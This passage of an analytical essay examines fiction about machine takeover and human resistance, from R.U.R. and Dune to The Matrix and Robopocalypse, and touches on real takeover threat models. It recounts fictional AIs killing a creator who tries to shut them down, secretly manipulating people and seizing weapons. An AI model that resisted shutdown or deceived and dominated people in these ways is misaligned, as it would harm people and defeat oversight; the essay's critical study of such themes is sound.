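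The prison result shows that people will give up reality to avoid something awful, which they might do even if they valued reality a good deal. Monaco is the better test because those students could have had both reality and great wealth, but half of them preferred to stay where they were. De Brigard explains this by *status quo bias*, the tendency to prefer what one has because one already has it. The same bias would make people outside the machine refuse to enter, so their refusal is poor evidence that they care about reality.

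The groups were small, with about 24 students in each, so the true figure for Monaco could easily lie between 30 and 70 per cent, and the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is a single student. Status quo bias also cannot be the whole explanation. If people cared only about keeping their familiar life, hardly any of the students who heard nothing about the real world would have risked it, but more than half would have.

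Loyalty to other people may explain part of the result. McConnell Center's *A response to experience machine* (2022) credits De Brigard with removing the worry about abandoning people who depend on you. He removes it for people in the real world, but a student who leaves the machine must leave her mother, or what she has always taken to be her mother. Basil Smith argued that wanting to keep such relationships is rational. Weijers tested that idea with a survey in *Experience machine experiments*, and his results suggest that relationships matter a lot. In *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (2025), De Brigard keeps his view and adds fear of risk as a second explanation. He also points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

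Given these results, a viewer's horror at the pods in *The Matrix* is weak evidence that she values reality for its own sake. She watches from outside the simulation and gives up nothing by refusing it. Cypher's real life consists of gruel, cold and killer machines, so his position is closest to that of the students who were told they were prisoners, 87 per cent of whom would have stayed. Unlike Cypher, the students were not asked to betray anyone.

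The film's rebels have a better case against the machines' domination than against the simulation itself. The people in the pods can at least talk to one another, which Nozick's tank doesn't promise, so the simulation cuts them off from less of reality than it first seems. But the machines farm them for power and deceive them, and the machines' agents can take over anyone's body at any moment. This is domination in Pettit's sense, and it would be just as bad if the world they experienced were real. Cypher makes a similar complaint about life among the rebels. When Trinity tells him that Morpheus set them free, he answers that all he does is follow Morpheus's orders.

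Wall distinguishes two versions of autonomy. In the looser one, a life is autonomous if the person chose it freely, so Cypher's new life would qualify. The stricter one requires people to go on making their own decisions. Cypher's life would fail that test, because he is asking the machines to make sure he never faces this decision again. Wall prefers the stricter version, partly because the looser one would count people as autonomous after they had freely given up nearly all control over their lives.

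### Is autonomy overvalued?

Stories devote far more space to the one person who objects than to the thousands who don't. Novelists also tend to work alone and choose their own hours, so they may not be the best judges of how much other people value independence. Someone who has spent thirty years caring for sick relatives might find the Culture's offer much easier to accept than Horza does.

University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* argues that losing the freedom to behave badly isn't always a loss. Machines that behaved more morally than people might, for example, stop people from favouring their own tribes. Raz would have agreed up to a point, since he thought autonomy was valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds both this claim and his view that bad options never matter too strong. Wall thinks that some people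 need access to bad options to have an adequate range of options.

Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, points out another limit Raz put on his theory. Autonomy matters so much to people in modern societies because in such societies "there is no choice but to be autonomous." People in other societies have lived well in roles they did not choose, and perhaps people in a machine-run world could too.

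The boldest version of the argument accepts domination. Robert Sparrow had used Pettit's ideas to argue that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and so diminish their freedom. Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* by asking whether that would be so bad, and compares such a machine with God. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, describe his suggestion as a benevolent machine that allows people as much freedom as they need and no more. They find this highly problematic if people understand how the machine works, and worse if they don't. The comparison with God also assumes that the machine is good, which is the point most in doubt. Believers trust God because they think he is perfectly good, but a machine is built by people who can make mistakes, as Sledge did.

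The charge of overvaluing autonomy is fairly convincing when applied to options and achievement. Beyond a certain point, more options add little, and plenty of people would trade some hard-won success for a cure for their child. The charge is less convincing when applied to non-domination, which protects everything else if the ruler turns out to be wrong. Someone who cared nothing for independence might still want non-domination for that protection.

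### What each story takes away

The table compares life under each machine with ordinary life in a reasonably free country. Several entries are matters of judgement.

| Story | Options | Unmanipulated choice | Non-domination | Achievement | Contact with reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Machine Stops" | Few | Reduced | Unclear | Mostly lost | Reduced |
| "With Folded Hands" | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Kept, until surgery |
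| "The Evitable Conflict" | Mostly kept | Lost, in secret | Lost | Mostly kept | Reduced |
| *Colossus* | Reduced | Mostly kept | Lost | Reduced | Kept |
| The Culture novels | Greatly increased | Doubtful | Lost to the Minds as a group | Reduced | Kept |
| *Prime Intellect* | Endless, but trivial | Mostly kept | Lost | Lost | Reduced |
| *The Matrix* | Mostly kept | Lost | Lost | Reduced | Mostly lost |
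| *WALL-E* | Few | Reduced | Lost | Lost | Reduced |

People have lost non-domination in both *The Matrix*, which is known as a film about reality, and *Prime Intellect*, which reads like a novel about boredom. It is the part of autonomy most often missing from these stories, though characters seldom mention it by name and instead complain about specific things such as the steak, the blocks or the martini.

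The remedies also bring losses. Neo regains contact with reality but gives up most of his comforts and many of his options. The Erewhonians make sure that no machine will ever rule them, but their law forbids anyone to improve even a clock. In *WALL-E*, the captain gives his passengers back the chance to achieve something by taking them to a ruined planet without holding a vote. Caroline gives up everyone's immortality along with her own. A citizen of the Culture who feels as Horza does can leave and bear the loss alone, which is more considerate but doesn't change the position of those who stay.

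## Resistance: its forms and why it so often succeeds

Outside the Culture, hardly anyone in these stories can leave, so people who object to a machine's power have to resist it. *Resistance* means deliberately acting to keep a machine from gaining power over people, or to reduce the power it has, against opposition from the machine or its supporters. Without that opposition, the action is just control, as when a parliament votes to replace its tax computer and meets no opposition.

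People in fiction resist by war, by sabotage, by personal refusal and by bargaining, and many stories combine two or three of these.

Daniel H. Wilson's novel *Robopocalypse* (2011) is about a war with an AI called Archos. Its creator, Professor Nicholas Wasserman, tries to destroy it after it announces that it has made humanity obsolete, but it kills him by removing the oxygen from his sealed laboratory. Archos then spends months testing people's reactions with what look like malfunctions, such as a household robot attacking the staff of a frozen-yogurt shop. The open attack begins at Zero Hour, when cars hunt down pedestrians and lifts drop their passengers.

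The survivors wreck roads and buildings because the robots travel badly over rubble. Members of the Osage Nation, who lead much of the fighting, capture walking robots and reprogram them. Archos jams satellite communication, so the groups fight separately until an English teenager destroys the tower sending the signal. Two years after Zero Hour, the groups attack together. A squad of robots that have escaped Archos's control storms its bunker in Alaska, and one of them destroys Archos.

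Sabotage needs fewer people. In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), a rogue AI called the Entity is taking over the world's nuclear arsenals one by one. To survive the war it is about to start, it needs to get into a digital bunker in South Africa. Ethan Hunt dives to a sunken Russian submarine for a module linked to the Entity's source code. He connects it to the Poison Pill, malware that his friend Luther wrote in an off-grid laboratory. The module and the malware together trick the Entity into entering a small drive instead of the bunker's mainframe, and a former thief named Grace traps it there just before it launches the missiles.

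In Ira Levin's novel *This Perfect Day* (1970), resistance begins with personal refusal. A computer called UniComp, or Uni, assigns everyone a home, a job and a spouse, and monthly drug treatments keep people docile. A young man nicknamed Chip joins a secret group that has learned to get weaker doses. Its members smoke tobacco and have more sex than the drugs normally permit. Chip wants to do more. Mises Daily's *Ira Levin and This Perfect Day* quotes the leader's reply that "a pipe and a few jokes" and some extra sex are all the freedom they can hope for. Uni's staff catch the group and drug them back into obedience. Years later, an earthquake delays Chip's treatment and his mind begins to clear. He shields his arm from the next dose, which changes his life completely but hardly affects Uni's power.

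Humans can bargain only if they have something the machines want. In *The Matrix Revolutions* (2003), Smith, a program that used to police the simulation, has copied himself over everyone in it and now threatens the machines too. Neo travels to the machines' city and offers to stop Smith in return for peace. The machines have already broken into Zion, the last human city, but they halt the attack. Neo then lets Smith copy himself over him, which allows the machines to delete every copy of Smith, and Neo dies. The Architect, the program that designed the simulation, promises to free anyone who wants to leave. When another program, the Oracle, asks whether she has his word, he asks if she thinks he is human, implying that a program would keep its word where a human might not.

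Once Smith is gone in the third Matrix film, the humans have nothing left to offer the machines, and nobody can punish the machines for breaking the peace treaty. In the fourth film (2021), set about sixty years later, the machines have revived Neo and put him in a new version of the simulation.

### An enemy that should have seen it coming

If the enemy is superintelligent, a successful war or sabotage is hard to explain. These three claims cannot all be true:

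1. The opponent is superintelligent.
2. A superintelligent opponent foresees the plans its enemies can form, and stops any that would defeat it.
3. Its enemies form a plan to defeat it, and the plan works.

The second claim doesn't require mind-reading. Someone playing chess against a strong program can't predict its moves but can be fairly sure it will win, because it will counter whatever they try.

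Writers who want human resistance to succeed have three options: make the AI less than superintelligent, give it a blind spot, or have it allow the resistance for its own reasons.

| Story | How the resistance gets so far | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| *WALL-E* | Opponent less than superintelligent | AUTO is an autopilot following one old order |
| *Robopocalypse* | Blind spot | Archos's surgical machines give a captive child the means to control robots |
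| *The Final Reckoning* | Blind spot | The Entity enters the one refuge where its enemies expect it |
| "The Life and Times of Multivac" | Blind spot | Multivac is too eager to make people happy |
| *This Perfect Day* | Allowed | The rulers recruit rebels who reach them |
| *The Matrix Reloaded* | Allowed | The machines let rebels leave the simulation and build a city |

In *Robopocalypse*, the AI Archos overlooks the danger of its own implants. In one of its labour camps, a machine replaces the eyes of ten-year-old Mathilda Perez with implants that let her see inside robots and later control them, and she guides the final attack by radio. Archos had planned the collapse of civilisation in one day, so it might have been expected to check what the implants could do, or at least to watch the children who had them more closely.

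The Entity's mistake is more believable. It wants to survive and has only one safe place to go, so its enemies can predict its destination without being cleverer than it is. Luther also works off the grid, and intelligence can't make up for information that a machine has no way of getting. Even so, the Entity told Hunt that it needed the bunker, so it should have expected a trap there.

*Colossus* takes the second claim more seriously, since the computer sees through the plan to disarm its missiles.

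The claim is weaker when the superintelligence starts at a large disadvantage. An ordinary player could beat the chess program if it began with only a king and two pawns against a full set. Likewise, a superintelligence with no weapons, money or allies might lose to people who acted quickly. This seldom helps fictional rebels, because by the time most of them get organised, the machine has nearly all the resources. Archos starts with very few, but they include control of the laboratory's air supply.

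Bargaining can work even when the AI predicts it. In *The Matrix Revolutions*, the machines could have foreseen Neo's offer and still accepted it, because they needed Smith gone. A personal refusal can also be predictable and still succeed, as long as the machine cannot or does not change the person's mind by force.

### When the machine allows it

After Chip shields his arm, he finds Lilac, a woman from the old group, and they cross to Mallorca in a boat they find on the beach. Other people who have escaped Uni live there, most of them poor. They can marry and work as they like, and they call the island Liberty. Chip begins to suspect that the boat was left there on purpose, and he is right. Uni steers people it cannot control towards such islands, where they can do no harm to the rest.

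Chip decides to blow up the computer's cooling system. The islanders warn him that others have left with similar plans and none has come back. One islander tells him, "Accepting and adjusting is all that's possible." Chip raises the money anyway, trains a small crew and gets as far as Uni's underground halls in the Alps, where one of his men pulls a gun on the others.

The man works for the programmers, who live in secret beneath the computer. They wear silk, eat well and escape the poison that kills everyone else at about 62. As Mises Daily explains, they offer a place to any rebel who gets that far, because they believe such people must be unusually determined and talented. Chip's predecessors never went home because they had joined the government.

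This is a clever way to stay in power. People whom the drugs cannot control end up on the islands, and the rulers then recruit the ablest members of each serious plot, much as presidents have given ministries to their loudest critics.

The scheme also has a flaw, because its entrance test favours good liars. Nobody reaches the programmers without deceiving Uni's scanners and advisers for a long time. If only 2 in every 100 recruits were pretending to have changed sides, the chance of at least one pretender among 50 recruits would be about 64 per cent. Chip pretends for nine months, and even lets the surgeons replace his one green eye, which he treasures, with a brown one. When the next party of rebels arrives with explosives, he takes them and destroys Uni.

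No superintelligence is in charge, though one might have noticed the flaw. Mal Warwick on Books points out that Uni makes no decisions on its own, even if people outside believe it does. The real ruler is Wei, one of the system's founders, who has stayed alive by having surgeons move his head onto younger bodies. Just before he dies, he admits that he enjoys controlling everyone. The programmers allowed the rebellion, but it succeeds because they are fallible humans.

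*This Perfect Day (Book)*, a page on Levin's official website, claims that the novel influenced *The Matrix* and suggests that the red pill may come from a red capsule that Chip receives. An author's website isn't a neutral source on his influence. But in the second *Matrix* film, unlike the first, the hero discovers, as in Levin's novel, that his enemies have been managing the rebellion all along.

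In *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), Neo reaches the Architect and expects to end the war. The Architect tells him that the first simulation was a paradise, and people rejected it. The machines later found that about 99 per cent of people would accept the simulation if they had a choice, even one they were barely aware of. The rest could eventually bring down the system, so the machines let them leave and gather in Zion. The machines destroy the city from time to time, and the One, a human with special powers, then helps restart the simulation and picks 23 people to found the next Zion. Neo is the sixth One. The prophecy that the One will free humanity, to which Morpheus has devoted his life, helps keep the cycle going.

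Zion cannot do without machines either. Councillor Hamann shows Neo the equipment that keeps its people alive. Neo says that people control these machines because they could shut them down. Hamann agrees, but adds that they would then have to consider what would happen to their light, heat and air. Zion controls its machines but depends on them, as any modern city depends on electricity. The rebels want to be free of one set of machines while depending on another, and most people who have thought about it would probably accept that arrangement.

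Neo breaks the cycle by refusing to restart the simulation, because he wants to save Trinity. The Architect warns him that everyone connected to it will die. Humans survive largely because the machines are in conflict with one another. Smith threatens the machines too, which gives Neo something to bargain with, and the Oracle has been working for peace behind the Architect's back.

If a machine allows a rebellion because the rebellion is harmless or useful, that explains why the rebels are still alive but not how they win. To explain their victory, Levin relies on fallible human rulers, and the Wachowskis rely on a conflict between programs.

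### Why the plot needs a war that people can win

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who did much to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, once tried to write a story about a person with superhuman intelligence. John W. Campbell, who had written "The Machine" and was by then a powerful magazine editor, turned it down. His letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In a 2012 lecture, Vinge said that stories set after the singularity are hard to write for much the same reason. If the most important characters are superhumanly intelligent, a lot of what happens is "not understandable any more to normal humans."

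An author can partly get round this. She can spend a month on a decision that her character makes in a second, and she knows how the story ends. These advantages help her write a character who seems brilliant while winning. They help much less when the character has to lose, because readers must be able to follow its mistake, and a superintelligence ought to have avoided a mistake that readers can follow easily.

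Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) is unusually realistic about what it would take for humans to defeat a superintelligence. Its human characters stop the Blight, a malevolent superhuman power, by delivering a weapon that no human designed or fully understands, rather than by outwitting their enemy. Using the weapon ruins countless civilisations.

Most authors choose an enemy that people can beat because a plot needs a conflict that lasts. If Archos, the AI in Daniel H. Wilson's *Robopocalypse*, had released a lethal virus early in the book and killed everyone within a few pages, the novel would have had no war to describe. Some AI risk researchers think a real takeover could be about as quick, with no chance for anyone to resist.

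Readers also want an enemy with motives they can recognise. Archos, which calls itself a god and is fascinated by life, is a familiar kind of monster. The Entity is as abstract a villain as Skynet, so *The Final Reckoning* adds a human opponent, the Entity's former agent Gabriel, whom Hunt fights on a biplane.

The hero's acts also have to matter. In the same film, humanity survives because a man plugs in a device while falling from the sky and a woman traps the Entity at exactly the right moment. Real protection against a dangerous machine might come from several hundred people who read logs and write tests. It would be hard to dramatize the work of so many people, most of whom would never learn whether they had made a difference.

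Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, observes that stories of machine rebellion make humanity the underdog against its own creation. Audiences like to see an underdog win, and a studio that has spent at least $300 million, as Paramount and its partners did on *The Final Reckoning*, has good reason to give them that ending. Defeat is less of a financial risk in print. Williamson could leave his hero sitting with folded hands because a magazine risked only a few pages on the story.

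### What readers may learn

In *Colossus*, the President willingly gives a machine control of his missiles. Someone who knew about machine takeovers only from *Robopocalypse*, where cars attack people, might expect a war and could miss a handover like this, or even applaud it.

Courage does not decide the outcome in these stories. Wilson's characters are brave, and their courage keeps them alive, but they owe their final victory largely to Mathilda's implants and the freed robots. The technicians who tampered with Colossus's missiles were also brave, but their courage did not help them.

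The most dangerous lesson of these stories is probably that there will be time to fight back after a takeover. Archos leaves its enemies two years to find one another, and the Entity leaves Hunt three days. Defeat comes early in the story, and a determined group can reverse it in the second half. A superintelligence that had really won would have no reason to give people that chance, unless it was sure that nothing they did could matter.

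The stories are right about the value of acting early. During the malfunctions before Zero Hour, Mathilda's mother, a congresswoman, proposes a law to defend people against robots. Archos considers the bill enough of a threat to attack her daughter with a talking doll. Passing it would have cost some money and annoyed the manufacturers. A few years later, humanity needs an army to get the same protection, and the congresswoman has died helping her children escape from a camp. As in the chess example, people who refuse early are playing before the machine has its pieces. In *Dune*, people ban thinking machines only after a war that an earlier ban might have prevented.

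However, refusing a machine early looks less harmful in fiction than it would be in life, because the author has already decided which machine is dangerous. Real people would have to refuse many harmless machines, and lose their possible benefits, to be sure of stopping one like Archos. The total loss could be large even if each refusal meant losing little. This is a reason to prefer measures that do little harm when the alarm is false, such as a trial period or a law that can be repealed, over destroying every machine.

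### In defence of the happy ending

Defenders of winnable stories can reply that people who believe resistance is hopeless won't attempt it, early or late. Goode assumes, without testing it, that knowledge alone doesn't draw people into public debate about a subject as technical as AI, and that they also need "evocative stories" to catch their attention and imagination. He means gripping stories in general, whether or not the humans win.

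Research on health campaigns supports the reply better. In 2000 Kim Witte and Mike Allen combined the results of earlier studies and found that frightening messages changed behaviour most when they also convinced people that they could do something effective about the danger. Frightened people who felt helpless tended to become defensive, for example by denying the danger. A film in which all resistance fails might have a similar effect, although a two-hour thriller is very different from a health leaflet.

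But a happy ending may also make people less likely to act. Goode notes that fiction can be cathartic and help people confine their unease about AI to entertainment. A viewer who has watched Hunt save the world may feel that somebody has dealt with the problem.

People don't always need to see a victory, either. *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war that leaves Kansas in ruins, drew about 100 million American viewers in 1983. Ronald Reagan saw it in advance and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed" and that his reaction was to do everything possible to see that there was never a nuclear war. He could still hope to prevent such a war, even though the film gave him no hope of winning one. A writer could treat AI in the same way, or let the heroes succeed while the congresswoman's bill is still in committee, though a film about that would have more trouble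 attracting a star.

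## Other readings: slavery, class and the owners of the machines

Some critics think that stories about people resisting machines are mainly about other people. In one reading, the rebellious machines stand for slaves or workers, and audiences fear the people they have wronged. In another, the machines stand for the companies and governments that own them. If either reading is right, someone could love *The Terminator* without worrying about computers, so the popularity of such films would be weak evidence of what the public thinks about AI.

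### A factory for cheap workers

Both readings can draw on Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.* (1920). Its Robots are made of artificial flesh, not metal. In the English version, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), Harry Domin manages the island factory that makes them. He tells a visitor, Helena Glory, that the best worker is the cheapest. The Robots' designer therefore left out everything that doesn't help with work, such as the ability to feel happy or play the piano. A Robot costs $150, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier, and does the work of two and a half people for less than a cent an hour.

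Domin promises that goods will become almost free and nobody will have to work. Ten years later, American workmen have smashed Robots, and people have armed the Robots against the workmen. Governments have bought Robots as soldiers, and the birth rate has fallen to zero. Universities ask for limits on production, but the company's shareholders refuse, and governments and manufacturers keep ordering more.

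Helena, by now Domin's wife, burns the formula for making Robots because she wants the factory to close. That same day, the Robots surround the house. The managers had hoped to trade the formula for their lives. Busman, who runs the business side, tries to buy the Robots off with half a billion in banknotes and cheques instead, but dies when he touches the railing his colleagues have electrified. The Robots kill every human except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. They then discover that neither they nor Alquist can make more Robots. The only hope left at the end is two Robots who have fallen in love.

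While they wait for the attack, the managers argue about who is to blame. Alquist blames everyone who wanted profit or progress, and says of the shareholders that "their dividends are the ruin of mankind." Dr Gall blames himself, because he secretly made a few hundred Robots more like people, and he thinks this taught them to hate. Busman replies that Gall changed only one Robot in a million. He thinks the number of Robots made a revolt inevitable, and that customer demand determined that number. Another manager blames the Robots.

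Čapek thought critics paid the Robots too much attention. Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* quotes his reply that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots." This doesn't rule out readings about slavery or class, since slaves, workers and shareholders are all human. The play's English wording also needs caution, because the translator merged two Robot characters and toned down the ending, according to Seton Hill University.

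### Slaves and workers

Kanta Dihal, who co-wrote the classification of hopes and fears, develops the comparison with slavery in *Enslaved Minds*, a chapter of the book *AI Narratives* (2020). She starts from the old dream of a life of ease, which those who achieved it usually did by making an exploited underclass do the work. A machine that supplies only muscle can take over that work without raising the same ethical questions, but a machine with a mind may not be able to. Dihal argues that if human slaves were right to rebel, intelligent machines might be too. A review of the book in *Resenha Crítica* places her argument in the grey area between persons and things.

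*R.U.R.* closely fits the comparison with slavery. When Helena says that her town council "engaged" some Robots to sweep the streets, Domin corrects her and says it bought them. Now and then a Robot throws down whatever it is holding and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this Robot's Cramp and send the Robot to be destroyed in the stamping mill. In 1851 a Louisiana doctor, Samuel Cartwright, likewise invented a disease, "drapetomania", to explain why slaves ran away.

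Domin's plan for preventing another revolt also has a precedent. He wants to build a factory in every country, so that Robots of different colours and languages will hate one another. Richard Ligon, who had lived on Barbados, wrote in 1657 that one reason the slaves there did not revolt was that they came from different parts of Africa and couldn't understand each other.

The comparison supports two separate claims. The first is that audiences enjoy robot revolts because their societies have feared slave revolts. Everything Is Horrible's *Revolt Against the Robot Revolution* makes this claim about white audiences. The best support for it comes from the historian Dustin Abnet, whom (Roughly) Daily quotes. He found that in the most common American robot story of the 1920s and 1930s, white men regained authority over robots who were supposed to be their slaves. This is stronger evidence than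 a close reading of one play because it describes the usual story across two decades, though it covers only one country with its own history of slavery.

Dihal's claim is about justice, and a writer can make it without frightening readers. Two of her examples emphasize justice more than fear. In *Blade Runner*, the android Roy Batty tells the policeman who has been hunting him that to be a slave is to live in fear, and then saves his life. In Jo Walton's Thessaly novels, the goddess Athena founds Plato's ideal city and brings in robots for the heavy work. Socrates discovers that the robots can think, and the citizens have to ask whether they have been keeping slaves.

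For a Prague audience in 1920, factory workers were probably a more immediate worry than plantation slaves. The Russian Revolution had happened only three years earlier. The word "robot" comes from *robota*, the unpaid labour that Bohemian peasants owed their lords until 1848. In their manifesto, the Robots address "Robots throughout the world" and call man a parasite, much as a communist might have described a factory owner.

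But the play also has human workers. The Robots take their jobs, and when the workers fight back, other people give the Robots guns. Čapek's Robots are therefore a working class that is also used to defeat human workers. Reading them simply as workers means overlooking the people they replaced.

Neither version of this reading fits all the stories. Nobody mistreats Forster's Machine, and Colossus seeks power to prevent war and never complains of servitude. Benjanun Sriduangkaew's *Machine's Last Testament* (2020) reverses the comparison, and Everything Is Horrible praises it for connecting its machines with the oppressors instead of the oppressed.

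### The company as a machine

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made that connection for the real world in an essay for BuzzFeed News in December 2017. Chiang, in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, begins with an example from Elon Musk, in which an AI that is supposed to pick strawberries destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. His argument runs roughly like this:

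1. The AI that technologists fear pursues one goal without limit and never stops to ask whether this is a good idea.
2. Nothing in the idea of superintelligence requires that. One could just as well imagine a kindly genie, or a mathematician that does nothing but prove theorems.
3. Technology companies already behave this way. They try to grow exponentially, destroy their competitors and avoid outside control.
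4. So the technologists have unconsciously modelled the dangerous AI on their own companies, and their fear reveals more about those companies than about AI.

Chiang doubts that the warnings about AI were a trick to distract people from what Facebook does with their data, because Mark Zuckerberg would then have issued the loudest ones, and he was fairly complacent about AI. Chiang's own worry was the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. He later told the journalist Ezra Klein, more broadly, that most fears about AI "are best understood as fears about capitalism", according to downes.ca's *Ted Chiang*.

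The essay is about forecasts, but it also describes some fiction well. In *WALL-E*, the order never to return to Earth comes from the head of Buy n Large, the company that built the ship and sold people most of the rubbish they left behind. John Steinbeck described a bank in similar terms in *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939). The men who come to evict the farmers say the bank is a monster: "Men made it, but they can't control it."

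The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agrees that companies and superintelligent machines could resemble each other, since both may pursue a target much narrower than what people care about. Facebook's employees, for example, know that people value time with their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this. But he objects that a resemblance between two things can't show that either one is harmless, just as the many similarities between a star and a fusion power plant don't show that fusion power is impossible.

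He also distrusts claims about other people's unconscious motives because they are so easy to make. For example, he suggests, physicists might have invented black holes because their own departments suck up all the money that should go to the humanities. He also thinks the history is wrong, because the theory came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Silicon Valley took it up later.

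Alexander is right about the logic. Chiang needs his second premise to get from "this fear resembles a company" to "this fear isn't about AI", and it is the weakest of the four. Being able to imagine a harmless superintelligence doesn't make a dangerous one unlikely. One commenter on the post added that a harmless one in a laboratory wouldn't stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. Several commenters defended Chiang by saying that his real subject was capitalism. That is mostly fair, although he also suggested that the doomsayers' fears need not reflect a real threat.

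The essay is more convincing as an account of where a fear comes from. People who have never met a superintelligence need a model to picture one, and a ruthless company is a convenient choice. The model has a limit, which Chiang partly admits when he says that corporations don't operate autonomously. A company needs staff, who can refuse an order, leak a document or go on strike, and a court can break it up, as the US Supreme Court did with Standard Oil in 1911. If a company replaced most of its staff with AI systems, it would lose some of these restraints. It would then be hard to tell whether someone who feared the company was afraid of the owner or the machine.

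### Can a story be about both?

Most good stories about machines are probably open to more than one reading. The journal Blackbird (2022), which republished *R.U.R.*, calls it partly a play about how the profit motive ends humanity and describes the factory's products as sentient slaves.

One rough test is to replace the machines with whatever they supposedly stand for and see how much of the plot still works. If the Robots in *R.U.R.* were ordinary human workers, they could still publish a manifesto, surround the house and refuse a bribe. But burning the formula would matter little to them, because human workers can have children without it, and everyone else would have little reason to stop having children. The last part of the play therefore depends on the Robots being artificial.

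The plot also depends on the owners. Old Rossum, the scientist who discovered the process, spent ten years on an artificial man that lived for three days. He was mad, according to Domin, but the danger to the world began only when his nephew or son (the play calls him only "young Rossum") saw a business in the process and started mass production.

The test can't show what Čapek intended, since an author may include something only because it makes a good third act. But it does count against the claim that the play is really about just one of these things.

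### Who rules when machines rule?

Some stories leave it unclear whether the machines make their own decisions or only carry out those of their owners. Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) and its prequels differ on this point in their accounts of the same war.

In *Dune*, the war against thinking machines ended some ten thousand years before the story begins. Herbert says very little about this war, which he calls the Butlerian Jihad, a name many readers take as a reference to Samuel Butler. An old woman of the Bene Gesserit, a powerful sisterhood, tells the young hero that people once let machines do their thinking, hoping this would free them. Instead it "permitted other men with machines to enslave them." The survivors made it a religious commandment never to build a machine in the likeness of a human mind.

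Frank Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson told the story of the war in three novels, beginning with *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002). In their version, a computer mind called Omnius rules many planets and enslaves their people. A robot named Erasmus, who experiments on humans, throws Serena Butler's small son from a balcony. She becomes the figurehead of the revolt, and in these novels the Jihad is named after her.

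| | *Dune* (1965) | The prequels (2002–04) |
|---|---|---|
| Who ruled before the revolt | People who had thinking machines | Omnius, a machine |
| What the ban guards against | New human masters, and people who no longer think for themselves | The return of machine tyrants |
| Whether a trustworthy owner would make a thinking machine acceptable | Possibly | No |
| How well the ban worked | It removed the machines but not the masters | It removed the tyrants |

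In the original, the ban is an odd remedy if the human masters were the main problem, because it takes away one of their tools and leaves them free to find others. By the time of *Dune*, an emperor and a few noble families rule everyone, a guild controls all interstellar travel, and one of the families keeps slaves. In the prequels, the machines were the tyrants, so a law against building more of them addresses the problem directly, no matter who would own them.

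Herbert's account and the prequels' overlap. One appendix to *Dune* includes conscious robots among the targets of the Jihad, and another sums up its creed as "Man may not be replaced", which is an objection to machines whoever owns them. The prequels begin their history with human conquerors called Titans, who used machines to seize an empire. One of them lazily handed too much of the work to his computer, and it took over. The prequels therefore keep Herbert's human masters but make them an early stage, which is a plausible account of how one owner's carelessness could turn rule by owners into rule by machines.

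### Nayler's two kinds of state

Ray Nayler's *Where the Axe Is Buried* (2025) depicts both rule by a man with a machine, as in the 1965 *Dune*, and rule by machines. In the Federation, a human dictator stays in power by having his mind moved into one new body after another. Most of Europe has handed government to AI Prime Ministers.

SFcrowsnest's *Where The Axe Is Buried by Ray Naylor (book review)*, from March 2026, explains why people accept the machine PMs. Countries with a PM have stable economies, low unemployment and fairly equal opportunities, and voters believe that a machine has no political bias. Officials carry out even a PM's strange decisions because the PMs have always turned out to be right. Then one PM starts doubling energy prices every half hour. Crowds riot outside a government office where a minor civil servant called Nurlan is hiding with colleagues and a few politicians,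 who have no more say over the price than the rioters do.

Reviewers differ about who is really in charge in the West. SFcrowsnest takes the arrangement at face value and says that the PM makes the main decisions, which would mean the rioters have lost control to a machine. Strange Horizons thinks the PMs only repeat the old systems "in shinier packaging", and blames a mechanical way of living that people keep up themselves. If so, the rioters are suffering under much the same government as before, but no longer have a minister to blame. The Libertarian Futurist Society's *Ray Nayler’s Where the Axe is Buried offers realistic cautionary tale* describes the novel as being about resisting tyranny, which applies to the Federation as well as the PMs.

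The novel gives some support to each. Nobody seems to own the PMs the way shareholders own the factory in *R.U.R.*, so Chiang's argument fits Nayler's Europe poorly. But people chose these machines because they distrusted politicians and feared human rulers, and a reader who sees only a warning about AI will miss that.

### What each reading predicts

The readings lead to different predictions about public opinion. If people mainly fear the owners, their worry about an AI system should depend heavily on who runs it, and people who distrust companies and governments in general should worry more. If they fear the machine, changing the owner should make little difference.

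A researcher could test how much people fear an AI itself, and how much they fear whoever runs it, by describing the same system to several groups and changing only the operator. Suppose an AI decides which patients a hospital treats first. Suppose also that 60 per cent of people are worried when told that a technology company runs it, and 35 per cent when told that the hospital's own doctors do. That result would suggest that both fears are real. The change of operator would account for the 25-point difference. The remaining 35 per cent would be harder to interpret, since some of those people might distrust the doctors as well. A survey that asks only whether people trust companies with AI can't separate the two fears.

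The slavery reading is harder to test this way. It seems to predict that people will be most uneasy about human-looking machines whose owners treat them badly, and that some of the unease will be guilt. A warehouse robot that looks like a forklift should bother people less than one with a face, even if both do the same work for the same company.

People's fears should also affect which remedies they support. If governments in *R.U.R.* had taken the factory from its shareholders, someone who feared only the shareholders might have been satisfied. But anyone who feared the Robots would still have had reason to worry, because the factory would have kept making them, perhaps faster than before, since the governments wanted more of them for their armies.

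## What the public fears, and whether the stories are the cause

Many people have the fears these stories describe. It is much harder to find out whether the stories caused those fears, because almost everyone has heard of the Terminator, including people who have never seen the film.

### The stories' themes in a survey

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports an online survey of 1,078 people in the UK. The researchers turned Cave and Dihal's four hopes and four fears into eight short statements, then asked people whether they had heard each idea, how they felt about it on a scale from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and how likely it was to come true. People who had never heard of AI, or weren't sure, skipped these questions. In the table, scores from 1 to 3 count as concerned and scores from 8 to 10 as excited or likely.

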